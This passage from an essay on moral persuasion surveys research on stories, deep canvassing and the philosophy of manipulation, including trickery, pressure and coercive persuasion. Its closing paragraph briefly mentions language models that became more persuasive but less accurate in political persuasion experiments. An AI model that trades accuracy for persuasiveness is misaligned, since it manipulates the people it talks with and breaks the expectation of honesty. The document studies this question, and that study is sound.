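Rorty admitted that sentimental education works only on people who "can relax long enough to listen". *The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* connects this remark with his view that sympathy requires security. A frightened militiaman, for example, is unlikely to read a novel. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* argues that sentimental education is not enough, and that we must also work out who is responsible when people's rights go unmet. Other critics add that the victims who most need protection often get no sympathy from anyone, so principles and laws have to cover them. Rorty could reply that somebody has to care about these victims before anyone will pass such laws.

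But he was wrong to call reason useless. When Marius asked his mother to picture a family in Oslo surrendering him to the Nazis, he was both making an argument and describing a scene. Hare's role reversal also does both.

### How stories get past resistance

People who know that someone is trying to change their minds often think of counterarguments, discount the speaker, pay attention only to what suits them or get angry (Murrar and Brauer, 2019, *Overcoming Resistance to Change*). A story may avoid some of this. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, give the example of telling someone that immigrants are only a small share of the population. He can easily answer that they will still compete for jobs, but he would find it harder to answer a story about a particular immigrant and her mother.

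Psychologists call readers "transported" when their attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the events of a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had students read about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The more transported readers were more likely to agree with what the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled fewer passages when asked to mark anything that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference.

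Identification, a closely related idea, means that a viewer takes on a character's point of view and forgets for a while that she is in an audience. Questionnaires on identification also tend to include questions about how much she wants to be like the character, so they may partly measure admiration.

### Experiments with films, radio and television

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people who watched films or television or listened to radio dramas. In 63 of the comparisons, the comparison group got nothing or something unrelated. The stories moved people 0.24 standard deviations in the intended direction on average, and behaviour shifted almost as much as attitudes did. But the average was 0.32 in laboratory studies and 0.11 in field studies, where the margin of error included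 zero.

Other meta-analyses have found larger and smaller effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of .19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that fit it, equivalent to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports a correlation of only .06 across 25 studies, and no significant effect for printed stories. These figures suggest that a friend would be more likely to persuade the meat-eater with a film than with a pamphlet.

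Rahmani and colleagues also found 14 comparisons between a story and a plain account of roughly the same facts. Stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so they may have no advantage. Their main strength could be that people choose to watch them. Rahmani and colleagues also note that few experiments have found broad changes in people's values. Attitudes usually change only on the issue in the story, so a film about pig farms may well change what the meat-eater thinks of pig farms without making her kinder in general.

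The best-known field experiment took place in Rwanda ten years after the genocide. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) studied *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two communities whose quarrel over land and government favours ends in bloodshed. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Paluck matched 12 real communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, researchers played four episodes to a group of 40 adults in each community. They listened as Rwandans usually do, together and often shouting at the characters.

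*New Dawn* hardly affected what Paluck calls personal beliefs. Its listeners were no more likely than the others to think that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. But their views of social norms (how people do or should behave) did change. They were more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to advise their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of giving that advice would have had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of *New Dawn*.

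At the end, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and quietly noted how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone typically suggested handing everything to the local authority, and the rest agreed. Paluck counted one dissenting opinion across the six health groups and seven across the six *New Dawn* groups.

The questions behind these results don't quite support the common reading that stories change norms but not personal convictions. Most of the "beliefs" were factual claims about violence and trauma, which these listeners had experienced themselves. One of the "norms" was what a person tells her own children about marriage, which sounds a lot like a personal attitude. Rahmani and colleagues also found almost the reverse pattern, with clear effects on attitudes and almost none on norms, though only eight of their studies measured norms.

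Television comedy can also change attitudes. Murrar and Brauer (2018), in *Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice*, had 193 white Americans watch six episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom about Muslims in a small Canadian town, or *Friends*. They hid the study's purpose by telling participants that each would draw one of 12 sitcoms from an envelope. Afterwards, viewers of *Little Mosque* rated Arabs at 70.5 on a 100-point scale of warmth and liking, compared with 64.2 among viewers of *Friends*. The gap between their ratings of white people and Arabs was 5 points, compared with 13 in the *Friends* group, and it was still much smaller than that group's four to six weeks later. A better mood can't explain this, since *Friends* had left people happier in a pilot study. But *Little Mosque* viewers were no more willing to volunteer for an Arab civil rights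 organisation or to ask for information about its campaigns.

In a second experiment with about 300 people, a four-minute music video about ordinary Muslim Americans raised warmth towards Muslims, while imagining a pleasant conversation with a Muslim did not. *Entertainment Education as a Means to Reduce Anti-Muslim Prejudice* replicated the video's effect with 203 people in Germany. Murrar and Brauer had found that identification with Muslims explained the effect, but the German study did not find this. The German viewers seemed to become less prejudiced because they felt less anxious about meeting Muslims and saw groups as more able to change.

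### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a canvasser knocks on a stranger's door, asks what he thinks about an issue, and listens without criticising the answer. The two then exchange stories from their own lives. In Kalla and Broockman's study of attitudes to unauthorized immigrants, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time someone had shown them compassion when they needed it. The canvassers hoped that voters would connect these stories themselves.

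In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a prominent study of the method, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, published in 2016. They randomly assigned 1,825 voters to a conversation about transgender people or one on another subject, and canvassers reached 501 of them. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice towards this group. According to *Post-treatment problems* (2025), support for a law against discrimination didn't rise until the third follow-up survey, six weeks after the conversations.

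In the immigration study, Kalla and Broockman tested whether the stories mattered. Canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters before the 2018 elections. One group had the full conversation, a second heard the same arguments and corrections of common misconceptions but exchanged no stories, and a third talked briefly about something else. The full conversation reduced hostility to unauthorized immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations on average over more than four months. Without the stories, the effect was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

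| Study and topic | Stories | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, transgender people | Participants' own, and a video | 0.16 |
| Experiment 1, immigrants | Participants' own | 0.08 |
| Experiment 1, immigrants | None | 0.02 |
| Experiment 2, transgender people | Participants' own, and a video | 0.08 |
| Experiment 2, transgender people | Video only | 0.08 |
| Experiment 3, transgender people | Participants' own, by phone | 0.04 |

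These averages include people who opened the door and then refused to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was somewhat larger, though still small. An effect of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile.

The conversations without stories were also shorter, averaging 5 minutes instead of 11, so length might explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in Experiment 2, and that padding the short version with extra arguments would only have introduced another difference. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that people warm to a canvasser who spends longer listening to them.

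Voters may not need to do much imagining of their own. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated hearing about someone's experience from being asked to imagine oneself in a similar situation. According to the summary in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), hearing about the experience worked just as well without the imagining exercise. The meat-eater's friend could tell her about the sow without asking her to imagine being one.

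Recent attempts to extend the method have had mixed results. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that conversations about racism increased support for policies on racial equity, but warns that the method is "not a panacea". In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI language model lead the conversation. Among 1,108 Americans, those who had this conversation were 0.12 standard deviations less prejudiced immediately afterwards than those who had discussed smartphones with the model. *Once We Too Were Strangers* (2025) tested a much lighter approach, in which researchers compared refugees' experiences with those of people's own displaced families. Five studies in Cyprus, Turkey and Greece found no increase in sympathy, and some people became more hostile. A family history of exile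 can evidently lead people to see refugees as rivals, or as unlike their own displaced relatives.

### One pig or a million

A story can change someone's mind without giving them a good reason. Rorty didn't worry about this, and described sentimental education as "manipulating sentiments". But stories can arguably do more than manipulate. In the earlier calculations, the meat-eater gave a bird's miserable life a value of −10 without considering what such a life contains. If she imagines it hour by hour and decides that −30 is more accurate, she is at least responding to the life she was supposed to be valuing.

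The psychologist Paul Bloom disagrees. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight. It falls on one person at a time, usually someone nearby or attractive, and doesn't increase with the number of people affected. In 1998, for example, two pigs escaped from an abattoir in Wiltshire and spent a week on the run. The British press named them Butch and Sundance, and the *Daily Mail* bought them so they could live out their lives, while its readers presumably continued to eat pork.

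Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics apparently made Rokia's story less moving. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people, those who read about a single victim gave no more than those who read the statistics. The bias toward single victims may be weaker than Bloom supposes, or may depend on the details of the appeal.

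Even if this objection is strong, people can combine stories with arithmetic. The story of one sow may help the meat-eater decide how bad life in a crate is, and she can then multiply by the number of sows. Bloom would reply that people rarely do the multiplication, and he recommends compassion, a concern for others that doesn't involve feeling their pain. That may be good advice for someone who already cares about pigs, but it offers little to someone who doesn't yet, and who may first need a story about a particular pig.

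### Stories for any cause

In the early 1930s, Ruth Peterson and Louis Thurstone showed schoolchildren in Illinois *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. The children became much less favourable towards black people, and much of the change remained five months later. Radio in Rwanda encouraged the genocide before anyone used it for reconciliation. A pig farmer could tell the meat-eater a true and moving story about a family that lost its farm when people stopped buying pork.

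A story may not serve the cause its makers intended. The American sitcom *All in the Family* made fun of a bigot called Archie, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Writing a New Story* reports that some viewers identified with him and saw nothing wrong with his slurs.

People can argue for any cause too, and nobody thinks that makes argument irrational. The more serious worry is that transportation into a story seems to make people less likely to look for mistakes, whereas hearing an argument encourages them to look. Green and Brock's absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes, and they came away with harsher views of psychiatric patients because of one murder that may have been fictional.

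Lowering a reader's guard can be defended. When people resist persuasion, they are often protecting opinions they are fond of, and a story may get a fair hearing for someone they would otherwise have dismissed. The reader can also check the story afterwards, by asking whether the case was typical and looking for a story told from the other side. She can apply Diamond's test of sentimentality too. A reader who knows pigs, for example, can object if a writer has given them implausibly human inner lives. But this checking takes effort that stories don't require, and a reader who skips it has no more reason to trust her new attitude than her old one.

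### Lives that nobody can imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't know what some experiences are like until we have them. Her examples include having a first child and the fictional case of becoming a vampire. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about. This makes it hard to decide about parenthood by imagining it, because a person can't picture the life and doesn't know what she would want once she was living it.

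If Paul is right, a story may make a reader feel that she understands a life when she doesn't. The problem is worse with animals. When the meat-eater imagines herself in a sow's crate, she imagines being there with a woman's memories and plans. The sow has no idea how long she will be there, which may make her suffer either less or more than a woman would.

One reply is to rely on people who have had the experience. Parents can say whether they are glad they had children, and someone who gave up meat years ago can say whether she misses it. Paul answers that a person who decides only on others' reports is no longer choosing by her own view of what her life would be like. She suggests basing the choice on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. That may suit someone thinking about parenthood, but the meat-eater wouldn't learn anything about the sow from it.

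A partial picture may be enough for her purposes, though. She only needs to know whether a sow's life in a crate is much worse than she had assumed, not exactly what it is like to be a sow. Unaided imagination isn't very reliable even about other people. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which trying to take another person's perspective didn't generally make people more accurate about what that person thought or felt, whereas asking the person did. Nobody can ask a hen, but researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest box when she is about to lay. That measurement is a better starting point for imagining a hen's life than a person's idea of what a hen would like.

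## Psychological manipulation

Rorty willingly described his own method as "manipulating sentiments", but most people use "manipulation" as a criticism. If the meat-eater's friend has run out of honest arguments, he could sulk whenever she orders chicken, hint that their other friends despise her for it, or wait until her dog is ill to bring up pigs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten such tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and "gaslighting" (making someone doubt her own judgment).

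Some influence is neither coercion, because the person can still choose otherwise, nor honest reason-giving, but not all such influence is manipulation. A man who dresses up for a first date gives a misleading impression of how he usually looks, yet hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure.

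### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The meat-eater may reason carefully, but something she hasn't noticed is affecting her conclusion. This definition is less demanding than one that requires leaving out a person's reasoning altogether, as hypnotists do in films. By that stricter definition, ordinary life contains hardly any manipulation, since even a person who gives in to someone's sulking has thought about it.

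Two cases from Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* show the appeal of this idea. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more eager. A baker leaves a fresh batch by an open window for much the same reason. Barnhill thinks the seller is manipulating people and the baker isn't. She rejects the hidden-influence account, but it explains these cases rather well. Passers-by know why a bakery smells of baking, whereas a buyer who feels at home in a strange kitchen probably won't realise that the smell is the reason.

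Psychologists study a similar effect called evaluative conditioning. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unfamiliar brand of soda, which people may come to like more if an experimenter repeatedly shows it alongside pleasant pictures. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average change of 0.52 standard deviations. That is several times the effect of a deep-canvassing conversation, but it is much easier to change what someone thinks of a new soda than what she thinks of immigrants.

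Conditioning also seems to work less well when people don't notice it. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects among people who were aware of the pairings. In *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired images with pleasant or unpleasant sounds. People's liking for the images changed when the images stayed on screen for a full second, but two experiments found no change when they appeared too briefly for people to be likely to notice them. *Learning to Dislike Chocolate* reports an effect even in people with little awareness of the pairings, though a weaker one. It is still unclear whether conditioning works on people who don't feel that they remember the pairings.

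So people usually notice the pairing, but they may not notice its effect on them. A viewer can see that a beer advert is set on a beach without realising that this is why she likes the beer. The effect may be hidden enough for Susser and his critics to agree on the case.

Conditioning doesn't obviously change anyone's values, though. The meat-eater might well go off bacon if a campaigner kept showing it to her next to pictures of infected wounds. But she wouldn't care more about pigs, just as someone who avoids oysters after being sick from them doesn't worry about the welfare of oysters.

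### Defending answers one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9, using a questionnaire on a clipboard. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments ought not to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they ought to.

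The experimenters asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed. People detected just under half of the reversals, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. People missed reversals even on questions where they had a view. The reversed answers they accepted were on average more than two points from the middle of the scale, and they missed almost a third of the reversals when they had originally chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

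People often fail to notice when a choice they made has been altered, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested this during a Swedish election campaign by secretly altering voters' answers on issues that divided the left from the right. The voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

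In both studies, the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they could not tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer experiment. In it, 140 people rated policy statements by marking a line on a tablet, and the software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, and the rest also had to explain them. People accepted just over half of the alterations. When they rated the statements again a week later, 41 per cent of their ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones where they had accepted an alteration, compared with 10 to 12 per cent for the other statements.

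The 41 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. People tended to correct alterations to the opinions they were most confident about, so the uncorrected answers must include some opinions that would have changed anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and the unaltered ones, because the software chose which answers to alter at random. By that measure, the alterations shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and by about 5 points after a week.

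Soon after accepting an altered answer, people who had to explain it had shifted about 26 points, compared with 17 for those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern. This counts against the view that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning, since reasoning produced much of the shift here. The participants did not realise that they had never held the opinion they were explaining.

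These results may not hold everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote, and people were less confident about the altered answers than about their own. Most of the statements also concerned policies rather than general moral principles. Hall and colleagues gave half their participants general principles, such as one about whether harming the innocent can be permissible, and these people were no better at spotting reversals. However, nobody followed up to see whether their principles had changed.

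### Subliminal messages, flags and bad smells

Much of the public fear of hidden influence comes from James Vicary, a market researcher. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. He later admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the effectiveness of such methods is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated".

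In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested tapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem. They gave half the listeners tapes with the wrong label. The tapes improved neither, but people tended to believe that they had improved in whatever the label promised. In an experiment by Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), flashing the name of an iced tea did make people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Even if that result is right, influencing which drink a thirsty person chooses is a much smaller effect than changing her values.

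Psychologists have also claimed that brief cues can change political and moral views without anyone noticing. Carter, Ferguson and Hassin reported in 2011 that a single glimpse of the American flag made people more favourable to the Republican Party up to eight months later. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a flag experiment from the same paper with 36 separate samples and found almost no effect.

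Disgust was a more promising candidate, because it seems closely connected to moral condemnation. In several well-known experiments, people judged wrongdoing more harshly if they were sitting at a filthy desk or near a bad smell. Landy and Goodwin combined about 50 such studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. When they adjusted for the likelihood that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, the estimate fell to −0.01. Eleven laboratories later repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had made people's moral judgments harsher. With over a thousand participants, they found little sign of the effect.

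These studies all concern incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to what a person is judging. A bad smell in the room probably won't persuade the meat-eater that eating bacon is wrong, but disgust at what she sees in a slaughterhouse might, because that disgust is at least related to bacon.

### Influence in plain sight

Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out tactics that people use openly. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips often work on people who know exactly what is going on. For example, a child who asks for a phone forty times a day is hiding nothing, and neither is a father who says that his daughter's holiday will make him ill with worry.

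Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even if they don't hide what they are doing. That is true of Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not of the child, whose parents know that the goal is to get a phone.

### Trickery

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle compared manipulating a person to adjusting their "psychological levers". The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has right and wrong settings. A belief ought to be true, for example, and an emotion ought to suit the situation. Noggle defined manipulation as trying to move a lever away from the setting that the manipulator believes is right. On this account, a liar is a manipulator, and so is someone who tells no lies but stirs up a fear that he knows is out of proportion.

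This also handles another pair of Barnhill's cases well. In one, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, she has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong, until she feels so guilty that she pays it back. His methods are nearly the same, but Janice has reason to feel guilty about embezzling and not about taking a trip. The difference can't be that one influence is hidden, because she can see what he is doing both times.

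Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition covers too much. Someone who persuades a generous woman to keep her money for herself may make her worse than she ought to be, but an open appeal to self-interest doesn't seem manipulative. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against the target's own interests, or is likely to on this occasion. In one of her hypothetical cases, a vice-president gets an insecure president to approve reckless policies by telling him that only a courageous man would make such tough decisions. An adviser who recommends the same policies on the grounds that they will win the president the next election isn't manipulating him.

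Applied to the meat-eater, the account runs into the very question that she and her friend disagree about. If he makes her feel guilty about bacon, whether the guilt is misplaced depends on whether eating bacon is wrong. Noggle can avoid settling this, since only the friend's own opinion matters, and the friend sincerely thinks she ought to feel terrible. But then a fanatic can never manipulate people with an emotion that he thinks they should have. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which catches the fanatic but requires everyone to agree on what deserves guilt before they can agree on who is a manipulator. (Whether people who deny that there are objective moral standards can draw the line at all is a question for metaethics.)

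### True evidence that misleads

A trickster can mislead someone using only true statements. Suppose that 20 inspectors visit 20 chicken farms, and three of them report severe suffering. Someone who read all 20 reports might put the chance of severe suffering at 15 per cent, which on the earlier figures is too low to make the meat-eater give up a chicken dinner. If her friend shows her only those three reports, all of them true, she may raise her estimate to 60 per cent and give up the dinner.

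People can also manipulate someone's choices through wording. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who wants an elderly patient to turn down an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she refuses it.

Someone can leave out facts without trying to mislead. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is arguing about abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about how a fetus develops that Bob would probably see as evidence against her position. She deliberately doesn't mention them because she is convinced he would be wrong to see them that way. Anna believes her conclusion, and gives Bob only true and relevant reasons for it. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The term doesn't cover leaving something out for lack of time, or arguing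 one side when the listener should expect it, as when a lawyer addresses a jury.

Anna is a difficult case for Noggle's 1996 definition because, by her own standards, she is moving Bob's beliefs closer to where they ought to be. If she has tricked him, it is about how complete her case is. Bob listens to her as if she were holding back nothing he would want to know.

### Persuasive definitions

Stevenson noticed that people can redirect one another's admiration by redefining a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that most words have both a descriptive meaning, which is their tendency to produce or express beliefs, and an emotive meaning, which is their tendency to produce or express attitudes. Calling an act courageous describes it, roughly, as something a person did in spite of fear, and also praises it. A word's descriptive meaning can change while the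 word continues to express praise.

*Persuasive Definitions* (1938) describes an imaginary community that calls people "cultured" if they are widely read and know about the arts. The word starts out as a description, but it becomes a compliment because people there admire reading and the arts. One member thinks that books and museums matter only because they can develop imaginative sensitivity, and he is annoyed that others praise the reading and ignore the sensitivity. So he announces that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. He hasn't discovered anything about the word, but if his neighbours accept the definition, they will start to admire imaginative people, because they are used to admiring whoever is cultured.

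A persuasive definition is meant to change what people favour by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning largely unchanged. Words such as "true" and "real" often signal one. Stevenson quotes a passage from Aldous Huxley about brewers' trade papers that praise "true temperance", which allows claret with every meal and several whiskies afterwards. The farming industry might tell the meat-eater that real animal welfare means freedom from disease, which a shed can provide as well as a field. Her friend might tell her that real kindness extends to other animals besides dogs.

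Both of them invite her to extend an approval she already has to something new without asking whether it deserves it. Barnhill discusses an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin that works the same way. When the United States renamed its War Department the Department of Defense, the new name implied that somebody was threatening the country, and people could accept this without considering whether it was true.

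A persuasive definition is a trick only when it presents a proposal about what to value as if it were a fact about a word. Stevenson's man could say openly that he wants people to admire imagination more and book-learning less, and give his reasons. The meat-eater's friend could ask what she admires about kindness and whether that gives her any reason to stop at dogs, which would turn his slogan back into consistency reasoning. Stevenson relied on examples and ran no experiments, so we don't know how often the trick works.

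### Pressure

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a student, Taylor, who hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He joins in because he thinks he will otherwise lose the room. His belief may well be true, and his worry is reasonable. Nobody has tricked him, yet peer pressure is one of the first examples of manipulation that people give.

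In their history of informed consent (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward and difficult, and he wants to stay on good terms with the doctor, so he takes it.

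In the 1950s, Solomon Asch measured group pressure by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth. People hardly ever got this wrong alone. When a roomful of his confederates all gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about 37 per cent of the time, although around a quarter never did. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found a rate of 33 per cent. When they used political statements instead, the rate was 38 per cent.

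Asch's participants conformed far less when they could write their answers down in private. Many of those who conformed in public had evidently kept their own opinion about the lines and changed only what they were willing to say. A researcher who asked them once, with the group present, could easily have mistaken this for a change of opinion.

Klenk's example of pressure is a man who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the horrible lunch he has cooked. Withdrawing affection is a quieter form of pressure, and it can last for years. For *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (2004), Assor, Roth and Deci asked students whether their parents had shown more affection when they did well at school, controlled their feelings or behaved as their parents wished. Students who said so were more likely to do these things, but they felt driven to do them, guilty when they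 failed, and resentful towards their parents. The study can't show that the parents caused this, since resentful students may remember their parents as colder than they were. Still, it suggests that pressure could give a person something that looks like a value to others but that she would be relieved to lose.

If the friend sulks whenever the meat-eater orders chicken, her only new reason to stop is to avoid his sulking, so she will probably still order it when he isn't there.

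Manipulation can't just be pressure either. Strandberg's tablet and the selected farm reports put nobody under pressure. Pressure also isn't always manipulative. A colleague who keeps sending the meat-eater sound arguments after she has asked him to stop is pressuring her, but most people would call him a nuisance rather than a manipulator.

### Coercive persuasion

The harshest closely studied attempts to change people's values by pressure took place in China and Korea in the early 1950s. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through what the Chinese Communists called thought reform. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers on their release from prison camps after the Korean War, and later studied American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. Newspapers called these methods brainwashing, but Schein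 preferred "coercive persuasion" because he found nothing mysterious in them.

In the camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men and rewarded informers, so that prisoners stopped trusting one another. They made everyone attend lectures and then discuss them until the group reached the required conclusion. They held back letters from home unless the letters contained bad news or almost no news. Treatment was worse in the prisons, where guards kept some of Lifton's subjects in chains and without sleep while cellmates denounced them for days, until they confessed to spying. Their treatment then improved, and they spent months in group study, where they had to go over their confessions and learn to condemn their former lives.

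Schein divided the process into three stages. Captors first "unfreeze" a person by taking away everything that supports his old view of himself, including friends, routine and privacy. He then changes, often by identifying with a cellmate who is further along. Finally, his new views "refreeze" if the people around him share them.

Much of this was coercion, which most philosophers distinguish from manipulation. But it is a useful test of what pressure can do, and it produced few lasting converts. Of the roughly 4,400 American prisoners of war who survived, 21 refused to go home, and most of those returned in later years. Some of the 21 were afraid of being punished for collaborating, so they may not all have been converts. Schein concluded that the camps had produced a lot of collaboration but very little change of belief. Most of the Westerners Lifton studied came out confused, and some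 sounded like converts for a while, but very few stayed that way.

Lifton met only people who had left China. People whom the process had thoroughly convinced were more likely to have stayed, particularly if they were Chinese, so his interviews may understate its power. The soldiers are better evidence, since nearly all the survivors could choose whether to return. Their return also fits Schein's last stage, because nothing reinforced the new views once the soldiers were back among people who had never shared them.

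### What trickery and pressure might have in common

In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed roughly that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This definition covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why the same word applies to both forging a video and sulking. Several recent accounts are attempts to find the connection.

In 2025, Noggle suggested that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. On his account, tricks lead to mistaken beliefs or misplaced emotions, while pressure leads to akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. A father who buys the phone after the fortieth request still thinks his son is too young for one, and gives in only to get some peace. Noggle's account seems right about nagging, but not about every kind of pressure. The wife who eats the horrible lunch may sensibly judge that eating a bad meal is better than letting her husband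 be injured. He has clearly manipulated her, but it is hard to find a mistake she has made.

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. She may do the wrong thing, or she may do the right thing for the wrong reason, as the meat-eater would if she ought to give up chicken but did so only to stop the sulking. On Renzo's view, a manipulator exploits her ability to reason rather than bypassing it, much as the choice-blindness experiments got people to argue themselves into a new opinion. It is hard to say whether the reasons that matter are those she would recognise, given what she already values, or those she really has, whatever she thinks of them. A friend who believes that everyone has a reason to care about pigs will see interference in an argument for eating pork that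 her butcher finds sensible.

Klenk argues that manipulation is careless, or "negligent", influence. The manipulator chooses his method because it works, not because it will show the other person what reasons she has. Klenk imagines a politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment only because she wants their votes. The voters believe nothing false about the environment, and nobody has pressured them, but she would have used bad arguments just as readily. Klenk's account also explains how someone can manipulate people without meaning harm or without realising it. Its weakness is that much harmless influence is careless in the same sense, including that of the man dressing up for his date.

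Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that nobody will ever find a definition. For him, manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that cases resemble one another in overlapping ways without sharing any one feature. The features include exploiting a psychological weakness, concealing what one is doing, getting into someone's head, and having effects that she doesn't want. What unites them is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a machine. The more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the better the metaphor fits. Cohen's account copes best with the variety of examples, and it explains why people argue about flirting and film music. It also gives them no way to settle the argument, because on his view there is no sharp boundary to find. (He doesn't think that manipulation is even typically bad, whereas most philosophers who write about it presume that it is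 wrong unless something excuses it.)

These accounts differ on whether systems without intentions can manipulate. Suppose an algorithm tries out thousands of versions of a web page and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest. It may settle on a design that a designer would be ashamed to choose on purpose. Renzo's account requires intentional interference, so under it the algorithm can't be a manipulator, though someone who uses it might be. Noggle emphasizes how the influence works, which makes it easier to include the algorithm if it succeeds by causing mistakes. The algorithm fits Klenk's account most easily, since it selects for what works, whether or not that shows anyone a reason. On Cohen's account, intention is one feature among several, so the algorithm could be manipulative to a lesser degree. The same would apply to the language models that became more persuasive and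 less accurate in the experiments on political persuasion, unless such models have intentions.

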